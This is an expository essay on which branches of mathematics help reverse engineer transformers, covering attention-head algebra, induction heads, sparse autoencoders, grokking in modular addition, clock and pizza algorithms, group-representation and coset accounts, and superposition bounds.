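# Which fields of mathematics can help reverse engineer transformers

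## What is there to reverse engineer in a transformer, and what could mathematics add?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. They usually compare this to reverse engineering software, where a programmer tries to recover readable source code from a compiled program. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) applied the comparison to the transformer, the architecture behind most modern language models. The transformer's parameters, a very long list of numbers, correspond to the compiled program. Developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the parameters, and nobody writes down the algorithm that the parameters carry out.

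Researchers have proposed many mathematical tools for recovering that algorithm, from group theory to topology to category theory. Whether any of them helps depends on what kind of object a transformer is, and on how much of the algorithm the simplest tool, linear algebra, can recover without them.

### The transformer as a function

In *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures*, Becker-Kahn (2024) treats a language model as a map from one Euclidean space to another. The architecture fixes a family of such maps, one for every point of a parameter space ℝᴺ, and training selects a point. Anyone with the parameters can evaluate the selected map on any input, differentiate it, or rerun it with one internal number changed. But we lack a description of what the map does that is short enough for a person to hold in mind.

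The models at issue are decoder-only transformers, which predict the next token of a text from the tokens so far. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens in the models of Elhage and colleagues. An embedding matrix E assigns each token a vector of d numbers, where d runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector which the model keeps for each token and to which every layer adds its output. (Models also need information about the order of the tokens. There are several ways to supply it, and the equations below leave it out.)

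A layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). With h for the residual stream before the layer, the update in Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, is

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. After the last layer an unembedding matrix U converts each vector into one score per vocabulary token, the logits. The softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, turns logits into probabilities.

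Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final residual stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP parts. Because U is linear, each logit is also a sum with one term per component. Layer normalisation complicates this by rescaling the vector before it enters each part. Elhage and colleagues fold most of the normalisation into the neighbouring matrices, which leaves a scale factor that varies with the input.

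The MLP acts on each token's vector separately:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ maps the vector into a larger space, typically with 4d dimensions, whose coordinates are the neurons. The function σ acts on each neuron separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Attention is the only part of the model that moves information from one token's vector to another's.

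### Inside one attention head

An attention layer runs several heads in parallel and adds their outputs. Each head has four matrices. Q, K and V (for query, key and value) map the residual stream to a much smaller space of r dimensions, often 64 or 128, and O (for output) maps back to the residual stream. In the literature, these matrices are usually written W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O.

Let i be the position that receives information and j a position at or before it. The head computes a score (Qhᵢ)·(Khⱼ)/√r for each j, and a softmax over j turns the scores into attention weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to one. The head then adds to the residual stream at position i the vector

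Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ O V hⱼ

The score equals hᵢᵀ(QᵀK)hⱼ, up to the constant √r. So Q and K affect the result only through the product QᵀK, and O and V only through OV. Elhage and colleagues built their analysis on this factorisation. The query-key matrix determines which positions a head moves information from, and the output-value matrix determines what the head does with that information. They say that most of the algebra was already known, and claim as new only its use for reverse engineering.

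An invented example, small enough to check by hand, shows what the factorisation buys. Take two tokens, A and B, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let U be the identity, so that the two coordinates of the final vector are the logits of A and B. The head has r = 1, with Q = (1, 1), K = (2, 0) and V = (3, 0) as rows and O = (1, 0) as a column. The products are

```
QᵀK = | 2  0 |        OV = | 3  0 |
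      | 2  0 |             | 0  0 |
```

The rows of QᵀK stand for the receiving token and the columns for the source token. A source A scores 2 and a source B scores 0, whichever token is receiving. In OV, the columns stand for the source and the rows for the output. A source A adds 3 to the logit of A, and a source B adds nothing. The head therefore attends to earlier A's and makes another A more likely. On the text "A B", the scores at the second position are 2 and 0, the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the head adds (2.64, 0) to the vector (0, 1). This raises the probability of A as the next token from 27% to 84%.

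If we replace Q with (10, 10) and K with (0.2, 0), every query vector becomes ten times as long and every key vector a tenth as long, but the model's output stays exactly the same. A researcher who interpreted the query vectors on their own would therefore be interpreting an accident of training. Similarly, we can rotate the residual stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour, so the stream's individual coordinates are unlikely to be meaningful.

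The same algebra completely describes a one-layer model without MLPs. Its logits are the sum of a direct term UE, which can only encode how often one token follows another, and one term per head, in which the matrix UOVE determines how each source token changes each output logit. Elhage and colleagues read such models as tables of "skip-trigrams", patterns in which an earlier source token and the current token together raise the probability of a particular next token. But each head's UOVE matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding the model to understanding a giant linear regression, because the algorithm is no longer mysterious but nobody can keep it in their head.

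### From observation to causal test

Linear algebra also has clear limits. If one records the attention weights on some input and holds them fixed, the logits of an attention-only model become a linear function of the tokens. But the attention weights themselves depend on the input through a softmax, and no similar step removes the nonlinearity σ from the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Inspecting an MLP's neurons one at a time mostly fails, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that attention heads often have the same problem, and argues that networks do not naturally divide into the components their designers gave them.

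Researchers therefore look for other units. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally and uses, such as the text being in French. Barez and colleagues require that the internal structure predict the property and that changing the structure change behaviour related to it. The structure is often a direction in activation space, the space of the numbers that the network computes at some internal point for a given input. In *superposition*, the network stores more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are not quite perpendicular. Superposition would explain the untidy neurons, although the survey treats it as a hypothesis for large language models and notes that such neurons can arise without it.

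A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is the standard tool for pulling superposed features apart. It is a small separate network that maps an activation vector h to a list z, several times longer than h and almost all zeros, and rebuilds h as Dz, a sum of a few columns of a learned dictionary D. Training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the second, the sum of the absolute values in z, pushes most entries to zero. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a given entry is large and proposes a label. A small error in the rebuilt vector shows that the dictionary fits the activations. It does not show that the network computes with those features.

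A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components, with the connections between them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers test whether a component belongs to a circuit by changing its activation. *Ablation* sets the activation to zero or to its average, while *patching* replaces it with the activation from a run on another input. For example, one might run a model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", copy one activation from the second run into the first, and see whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. The effect of a component is M(normal run) − M(altered run), where M is a score such as the difference between the logits of two answers. Patching every connection separately takes one run per connection. Edge attribution patching, a common shortcut, estimates the effects of all the connections from two forward passes and one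 backward pass. It does this by replacing the exact difference with a first-order Taylor approximation, so it misses effects that are not close to linear.

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as taking a system apart (decomposition), guessing what each part does (description) and checking the guess (validation). The best-known example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in a two-layer attention-only model. They first used the parameters to measure how strongly each second-layer head draws on the output of each first-layer head. A few second-layer heads stood out because their keys depended on one particular first-layer head. The team then looked at these heads' attention weights on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, where names such as Dursley recur and are split into several tokens. The heads often attended to the token that had followed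 an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raised the probability of that token coming next.

The proposed mechanism uses two heads. A first-layer head copies information about each token into the residual stream of the next token. The key matrix of the second-layer head reads this information, so in a text "… B C … B" the query from the second B matches the position of C. The output-value matrix then raises the logit of C. To check this against the weights, the team computed the eigenvalues of the matching and copying matrices and found them strongly positive in all the induction heads. Later ablations, reviewed by Barez and colleagues, support the claim that in attention-only models these heads contribute causally to in-context learning, the use of earlier text in the prompt to improve predictions.

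The account also held up in outline after a bug was corrected, though the model turned out to be more complicated. The original diagram of which heads feed into which was made with a library that multiplied matrices in the wrong order, so it measured something narrower than intended. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

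### What a field of mathematics might supply

This small body of work includes examples of four different contributions mathematics can make. It helps to keep them separate, because people can easily mistake enthusiasm about one for evidence of another.

A field of mathematics can supply a **vocabulary**. Elhage and colleagues write a head as a tensor product, A ⊗ OV, where A mixes across positions and OV acts on each vector. If one head feeds its output through the value matrix of a later one, the pair behaves like a single head with attention pattern A₂A₁ and output-value matrix (O₂V₂)(O₁V₁). The notation makes this easy to see, but it would be equally true written in sums and indices, and a vocabulary alone is not a claim that could turn out false.

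A **measurement** assigns a number to something that researchers previously judged by eye. A positive eigenvalue of UOVE means that some combination of tokens, when a head attends to it, raises its own logits, which is roughly what copying is. A random matrix is expected to have as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, ten of the twelve heads in a one-layer model had clearly positive spectra, which matched what reading the tables had suggested. But positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that every token raises its own logit. The matrix with rows (4, 3) and (−2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet its second token lowers its own logit by 1. The paper acknowledges such cases and calls the statistic strong evidence but not proof.

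A **prediction** is a claim about a result, made before anyone has checked it. If induction heads match and copy, they should work on sequences of random tokens repeated several times. Such sequences look nothing like the training text, and knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help with them. Elhage and colleagues tested this and found that the heads attended to the positions the theory predicted. I think a test like this is stronger evidence than the eigenvalues, because a head that had only learned common phrases would fail it.

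A **guarantee** holds for every case under stated assumptions, including cases nobody has inspected. In a one-layer attention-only model, one matrix determines how strongly a head attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep", and another determines what the head then adds to the logits of "mind" and "bay". A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that errors of this kind occur frequently in trained models. The guarantee covers only one head, and other components may cancel the mistake before it reaches the output.

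All four examples use only matrix products and eigenvalues, so when a more elaborate branch of mathematics is applied, it is fair to ask whether ordinary linear algebra would have done as well. Most of a transformer's parameters are entries of matrices, so linear methods take little effort to apply, and everyone in the field already has them. Elaborate methods also tend to return some structure from any large set of activations, and only a comparison can show whether the extra machinery was needed to find it. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the field's persistent faults, since authors often fail to check a new method against random activations, single neurons or purely behavioural tests.

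How to judge whether a simpler tool does as well depends on the contribution. A new measurement should beat principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, or a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. A prediction should not already follow from the simpler account, and a guarantee should not already follow from the rank of a matrix. This test does not unfairly favour linear algebra, because linear algebra alone cannot describe softmax or σ. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo a fixed number using a method based on Fourier transforms. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect, and the right mathematics was not the kind one would have tried by default.

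### How far the field had come by late 2026

Barez and colleagues survey methods up to mid-2026. They report that by then researchers had used SAEs to extract millions of features from models with billions of parameters, and that altering some of these features changed the models' behaviour. Circuit methods had also moved beyond whole heads and layers. The Circuit Tracer method replaces a model's MLPs with a sparse, more readable approximation. For a single prompt, it then draws a graph of which features influenced which others in predicting the next token. The graph describes the approximation, so a mechanism missing from the graph may still exist in the original model. Training the approximation for a model of nine billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours, and they consider extending the method to frontier models intractable for now.

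Even where the methods can be applied, their explanations are incomplete. A circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour it is meant to explain. Most circuit methods explain the choice of one token, but the behaviours that matter may unfold over thousands. The field has no agreed standard of evaluation, and researchers disagree about its aims. Some groups seek a complete account of a model's computation, while others are content with whatever helps on a practical safety task. It also remains doubtful whether trained networks are regular enough for a complete account to exist.

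Barez and colleagues call the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer "largely untested". One of the studies they review tested part of it in 2026. Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents tools for reading a model's activations and asked them to predict how the model would have behaved in altered situations. These agents did no better than agents that had only the transcripts.

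## Can algebra identify the algorithm a network has learned?

Much of the work on learned algorithms uses one toy task, adding two numbers modulo a fixed number p, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by p. A clock does this with p = 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 o'clock ends at 1. Researchers can test a network on every possible input and know the mathematics of the task completely, so this should be one of the easiest cases in which to identify a learned algorithm using algebra.

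### Addition as rotation

The numbers 0 to p − 1, with addition modulo p, form a *group*. A group is a set with an associative operation that combines two elements into a third. One element (here 0) leaves every other element unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. This group is called cyclic because repeatedly adding 1 leads back to 0.

A *representation* of a group assigns an invertible matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that ρ(g)ρ(h) = ρ(gh), where gh is the result of combining g and h. For addition modulo p, we can choose a whole number k, called the frequency, and represent each number a as a rotation of the plane by the angle 2πka/p. Rotating by the angle for a and then by the angle for b has the same effect as rotating by the angle for a + b. Adding p to a number adds k full turns, which don't change the rotation.

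A representation is *irreducible* if the only subspaces that all its matrices preserve are the zero subspace and the whole space. The rotations above are irreducible when p is an odd prime and k is not a multiple of p, because no line through the origin maps to itself under all of them. Any function on a finite group is a sum of pieces, one for each irreducible representation. For a cyclic group, this decomposition is the discrete Fourier transform, which writes a list of p numbers as a sum of waves. The *character* of a representation at g is the trace of ρ(g), the sum of its diagonal entries. A rotation by θ has character 2cos θ, which is largest when θ = 0.

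This gives a way to find a sum by scoring every candidate answer c with cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), which is half a character and reaches 1 only when c is correct. With p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, the sum is 9, so the correct answer is 2. The scores are:

| Frequency | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 | c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
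| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the correct answer scores about 0.38 higher than the runner-up. With all three, the margin is 3.5, because the waves all peak at c = 2 and cancel elsewhere. Averaging the three rows instead of adding them still leaves a margin of 1.17. Using several frequencies matters more as p grows, since a single frequency would leave a margin of only 0.0015 at p = 113.

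### A transformer that learned to add modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This long delay between fitting the training data and generalising is called *grokking*. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in two-layer transformers. Some researchers then suspected that the transformer architecture caused it, but according to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), others soon saw it in different kinds of deep network.

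The evidence from the weights begins with the embedding matrix. A Fourier transform over the 113 input numbers could have spread across 56 frequencies, but only six had any real size, and later parts of the model used five of them. The team then multiplied the MLP's output matrix by the unembedding matrix, which gives the direct map from neurons to logits. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five key frequencies, reproduced this map with an error below 0.55% of its size. Projecting the neurons' activations onto one of these directions gave approximately

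44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), where w = 2π·14/113.

This is very nearly 44.1 cos(w(a+b)), by the cosine addition formula. For each of the ten directions, the matching formula explained between 93% and 98% of the variance.

Ablations supported the same account. Removing any key frequency from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the key frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so the rest was apparently noise. When the team deleted the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the model did worse than uniform guessing.

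A Fourier transform is a change of basis, which is linear algebra, but the algebra of the task determined which basis to use in advance and gave an equation for each later step. Principal components are computed from the data alone. The slides for a talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability & Mathematics*, include earlier plots of such embeddings, one of them made with principal components, but it would be hard to anticipate from a picture of circles that five cosine terms explain 95% of the logit variance.

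Nanda and colleagues also used the algorithm to study how the network learned to generalise. They defined two progress measures that change smoothly while test accuracy still looks flat. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data after the key frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on them. The network memorised the training data during the first 1,400 passes. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall while training and test loss barely moved, so the network was building the circuit before its test accuracy improved. Test loss fell suddenly only in the last phase, when weight decay (a pressure towards small weights during training) removed what remained of the memorised solution.

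These measures are of limited use for forecasting because computing them requires the frequencies of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will come. Barez and colleagues credit Varma and colleagues (2023) with a later account in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising circuit that needs less weight to do the same task. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", where a network that has generalised loses the ability, and "semi-grokking", where delayed generalisation is only partial. These predictions depend on the relative efficiency of the circuits and hardly at all on Fourier analysis.

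### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that small changes to the architecture can change the algorithm a network learns. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with constant attention weights. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles and reached the right answers.

The networks with ordinary attention mostly used the algorithm above, which Zhong and colleagues call the *clock*. It needs to multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b, and attention can do this because it multiplies weights that depend on the input by values that also depend on it. The constant-attention network used another method, the *pizza*. With w = 2πk/p, it averages the two points on the circle, which gives

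cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

This midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line at half the angle of the sum. It may lie on either side of the centre, since the first factor can be negative, but doubling the angle removes the ambiguity. ReLU neurons can do the doubling approximately, because they can form absolute values and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score for c comes out as

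|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The extra factor makes some sums harder than others. In the earlier example, 3 and 6 lie almost opposite each other on the circle of frequency 1, so their midpoint is close to the centre. The factor at this frequency is 0.22, which shrinks the margin from 0.38 to 0.08. The factors at frequencies 2 and 3 are 0.90 and 0.62, and adding all three frequencies raises the margin to about 1.5.

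To test this difference, researchers can check whether the correct logits depend on a − b, as they should in a pizza but not in a clock. They can also compare the gradients of a logit with respect to the two embeddings. These should match in a pizza, which uses the embeddings only through their sum, but not in a clock. The gradients' cosine similarity was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one. After Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network's embeddings to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits. The clock formula explained 75%, which might have seemed like decent support without the pizza formula for comparison.

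Zhong and colleagues then varied the amount of attention continuously from none to all. The networks switched fairly abruptly from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Many networks fitted neither description, and the best-known result in the area describes only a minority of the networks in these experiments. Among one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy, only 34% had circular embeddings, and the share was 6 to 12% for transformers with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks use for future study.

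### Representations or cosets?

A harder version of the task replaces addition with the composition of permutations. The group S₅ contains the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and the order of two rearrangements matters. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group. The network looks up matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) representing a and b, multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each candidate c the score tr ρ(abc⁻¹). The score is highest when c = ab, because abc⁻¹ is then the identity. One can always choose ρ so that its matrices preserve lengths, and the identity has the largest trace of any such matrix. For a cyclic group, this is the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found.

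Chughtai and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons. In their main network, the embeddings contained only two of the six non-trivial irreducible representations of S₅. The *sign* representation records whether a permutation involves an even or odd number of swaps, and the *standard* representation permutes five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Their characters explained 85% of the variance in the logits. Removing the standard representation's product ρ(ab) from the neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the loss from guessing.

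But that product made up only 11% of the variance in the relevant neurons. Most of the rest came from ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately, and Chughtai and colleagues did not work out in detail how ReLU neurons could multiply two four-by-four matrices. They found that networks trained from different random starts learned different representations, and different numbers of them. They concluded that the general algorithm was universal but the particular circuits were not.

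In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same architecture but found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices, except for the one-dimensional sign representation, whose matrices are just +1 and −1. They explain the network's algorithm using *subgroups* and *cosets*. A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group, and a coset is the set obtained by combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element. For example, the permutations in S₅ that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup, and those that send 1 to 5 form one of its cosets.

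In this account, a neuron detects a single fact about the product of two permutations, such as whether it sends 1 to 5. If the permutation applied first sends 1 to position m, and the one applied second sends position n to 5, then the product sends 1 to 5 exactly when m = n. In an example from Stander and colleagues, one input to the neuron takes a value from the list 4, 2, 0, −2, −4 according to the coset of the left permutation, and the other takes a value from the negated list according to the coset of the right one. The two inputs cancel exactly when the positions match. Twenty-five such facts, one for each starting position and destination, are more than enough to identify any permutation of five objects.

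The evidence for this was also strong. In 228 networks trained on S₅ and S₆, more than 99% of neurons showed at least some concentration on the cosets of a subgroup, and most were almost constant on each coset. Flipping the sign of both inputs left accuracy at 100%, but flipping only one reduced it to zero, as expected if the inputs work by cancelling. The most distinctive test replaced ReLU with the absolute value. ReLU outputs zero for both negative sums and zero, so this change should help if the coset account is right. The loss fell by a factor of several million, an improvement that the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

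### Why the same weights supported two readings

The two accounts predict very similar outputs. If a network scores a candidate c by counting the positions at which c agrees with ab, the score is the number of objects that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, which is exactly one more than the standard character of abc⁻¹. A network that counts cosets and one that multiplies matrices would therefore rank the answers identically, so a good fit between logits and characters does not distinguish them.

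The weights were ambiguous for a related reason. A Fourier transform over the group shows which irreducible representations a neuron's weights use, but the standard representation contributes a sixteen-dimensional space of functions on S₅, and the neurons might use very particular functions within that space. Stander and colleagues noticed the special form of these functions. However, a typical function that is constant on cosets involves several irreducible representations, and their account does not explain why each neuron uses only one.

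*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes a structure that accounts for both observations. For a representation ρ, it defines a *ρ-set* as a set of vectors that every matrix ρ(g) permutes, such as the five evenly spaced points. Each neuron's input weights have the form uᵀρ(g)w, where u belongs to such a set and w is a fixed vector. Each weight is therefore a combination of the entries of ρ(g), as Chughtai and colleagues observed. For each vector v in the set, the elements g that carry v to u form a coset, and the weight is the same for all of them. Conversely, any function with both properties comes from a ρ-set.

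They could also say how the neurons work together. There is a neuron, or a group of neurons, for every pair of vectors u and v in the set, and its contribution to the logit of c is

−uᵀρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)v · ReLU(w·u − w·v).

If c is correct, the matrix in the middle is the identity. A pair with u = v then contributes nothing, because its ReLU value is zero. For the five evenly spaced unit vectors, any other pair has uᵀv = −1/4, so it adds a quarter of its ReLU value. A wrong c shuffles the vectors, so some pairs with u ≠ v line up and subtract their full ReLU value. The correct c therefore gets the highest score, even though no neuron computes a matrix product.

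The new account also solved a puzzle from the earlier work, which was why networks learned the standard four-dimensional irreducible representation of S₅ far more often than the other four-dimensional one. The standard representation's smallest ρ-set has five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The other's has ten vectors, so a complete circuit needs 100. Ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest ρ-set matches how often networks learn them, but ranking them by dimension does not.

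Wu and colleagues then used proof to test the explanations, converting each into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. Across 100 networks trained on S₅, the ρ-set program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. The coset program gave no guarantee for any network. This does not refute the coset account, because the conversion may have relied on overly pessimistic assumptions. All 100 networks showed the patterns that both earlier teams had reported, but Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks. In many of the others, they found specific departures from their account, such as a vector w that differs between neurons in the same circuit.

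They also repeated the causal interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm as described, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. An intervention can rule out an explanation if its prediction fails, but if the prediction holds, other explanations may have predicted the same result. This seems to be the main reason careful researchers could disagree about networks with 128 neurons and 14,400 possible inputs.

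In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues (2025) looked for agreement at a more abstract level. They started from the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that the remainders on division by 3 and by 5 determine a number modulo 15. If these are 1 and 4, the number is in the cosets {1, 4, 7, 10, 13} and {4, 9, 14}, so it must be 4. A prime modulus has no useful subgroups, so they defined *approximate cosets*, which include the set of numbers on which a neuron is positive.

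In the table for 3 + 6 modulo 7, the scores are positive for {1, 2, 3} at frequency 1, for {2, 5, 6} at frequency 2 and for {0, 2, 4} at frequency 3. Only 2, the correct answer, belongs to all three sets. On this account, clock and pizza networks are two implementations of the same template, and the number of frequencies it needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues report that the template fits every architecture they tested. But it is this general because it leaves out the step where the clock and the pizza differ, so working out which sums are difficult for a network still requires knowing which of the two it uses.

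### From toy groups to language models

Stander and colleagues note that, unlike researchers studying real models, they had every possible input, a complete basis for the functions a neuron might compute, and a small network. Ordinary arithmetic also fits the algebra less well. The whole numbers up to 999 do not form a group under addition, because sums above 999 fall outside the range instead of wrapping around.

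Some of the geometry also seems to appear in language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark argued in 2025 that these models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circular coordinates with one that grows steadily with the number, and proposed that they add using a version of the clock algorithm. Language models also have circular features for days of the week and months, which naturally repeat in a cycle.

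Nikankin and colleagues concluded instead that the network uses a "bag of heuristics". They found a sparse set of MLP neurons that each respond to a simple condition, such as the result falling in a certain range or having a certain remainder, the digits following a pattern, or the two operands being equal. Together these neurons favour the correct answer, though none computes it alone.

These two accounts may conflict less than they appear to. A neuron that responds to results ending in 3 is constant on cosets of the multiples of ten, and its response is also a sum of waves that repeat every ten numbers. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 has no such description, although the steadily growing coordinate of the helix could provide its input. To show that the two accounts describe one mechanism, someone would have to explain how a language model's neurons combine as well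 as what each responds to, as Wu and colleagues did for S₅.

In a follow-up, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested whether the heuristics depend on how a problem is written. They gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as equations, Python code and word problems. For each format, they used patching to rank the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer. The three rankings overlapped most when limited to the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, which suggests that the formats share a core group of neurons, with other neurons specific to each format. The shared neurons also tended to follow the same kinds of heuristic in every format.

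Naganna and colleagues then looked at calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most of the errors, including more than 97% of those in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the model uses a shared circuit rather than a separate one for each format, and that such failures come from the state of that circuit.

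The result is good evidence that the shared neurons carry what the model needs to answer correctly, but weaker evidence about how the model calculates, because the successful run had the same operands and therefore the same answer. In the largest model, the study covered layer 16 onwards, where a linear probe could first read the answer reliably. Copying activations from these layers could transfer a result that the model had already partly worked out.

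## How many features fit in a space of limited dimension?

For the modular-addition networks, researchers could list every function that a neuron might usefully compute. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and it would probably have many more entries than the model has dimensions. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites a study in which researchers found about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, and thought they were probably still orders of magnitude short of the full number. A residual stream has at most tens of thousands of dimensions, so if features are directions, they can't all be perpendicular to one another, though most pairs can be nearly so.

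### Nearly perpendicular directions

At most n directions in an n-dimensional space can all be perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. One way to show this is with random vectors whose n coordinates are each +1/√n or −1/√n, so that every vector has length one. The dot product of two such vectors is an average of n random signs, which mostly cancel. The probability that its absolute value exceeds ε is at most 2exp(−ε²n/2). Adding this up over all pairs shows that there is a set of about exp(ε²n/4) vectors in which no two have a dot product larger than ε in absolute value. With 4,096 dimensions, that comes to about 28,000 vectors for ε = 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ for ε = 0.2.

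The *Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* generalizes this result. It states that a linear map can place any N points in a space whose dimension is proportional to (log N)/ε², while changing every distance between them by a factor of at most 1 ± ε. If the points are the origin and the tips of N perpendicular vectors, the images of those vectors are nearly perpendicular.

The small deviations have a cost. Suppose each feature i has a unit vector wᵢ, and the network reads the feature's value from an activation h as wᵢ·h. If only feature j is active, with value 1, the reading for feature i should be 0 but is wᵢ·wⱼ. This error is called *interference*. The *Welch bound* limits how small it can be. For N unit vectors in n dimensions, with N at least n, the largest interference has a size of at least

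√((N − n) / (n(N − 1))).

The proof uses only linear algebra. Let W be the matrix with the vectors as its columns, so that WᵀW contains all their dot products. The diagonal entries of WᵀW are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to N, and at most n of them are non-zero. The squares of the eigenvalues therefore add up to at least N²/n, and this sum equals the sum of the squares of all the entries. The diagonal contributes N, so the squares of the other N(N − 1) entries add up to at least N²/n − N.

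For example, take three unit vectors in the plane at 120 degrees to one another: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each pair has a dot product of −0.5, and the Welch bound for N = 3 and n = 2 is 0.5, so no arrangement has a smaller maximum absolute dot product. If only the first feature is active, h = (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU recovers the features perfectly by replacing the negative readings with zero. If the first two features are active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the ReLU recovers the right features at half their strength. If all three are active, the vectors cancel and h is zero.

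### What small networks do with too many features

The triangle works well only if features are rarely active together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training would find such arrangements. Their toy model compresses N feature values x into n numbers, h = Wx, and tries to rebuild them as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared errors, each weighted by its feature's importance.

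With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the others. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wⱼ·wᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second grows with interference. In this linear model it never pays to store more than n features, and the best solution is essentially principal component analysis. With the ReLU, and a single active feature of value 1, the interference term becomes Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)². Negative interference then costs nothing, and a slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference.

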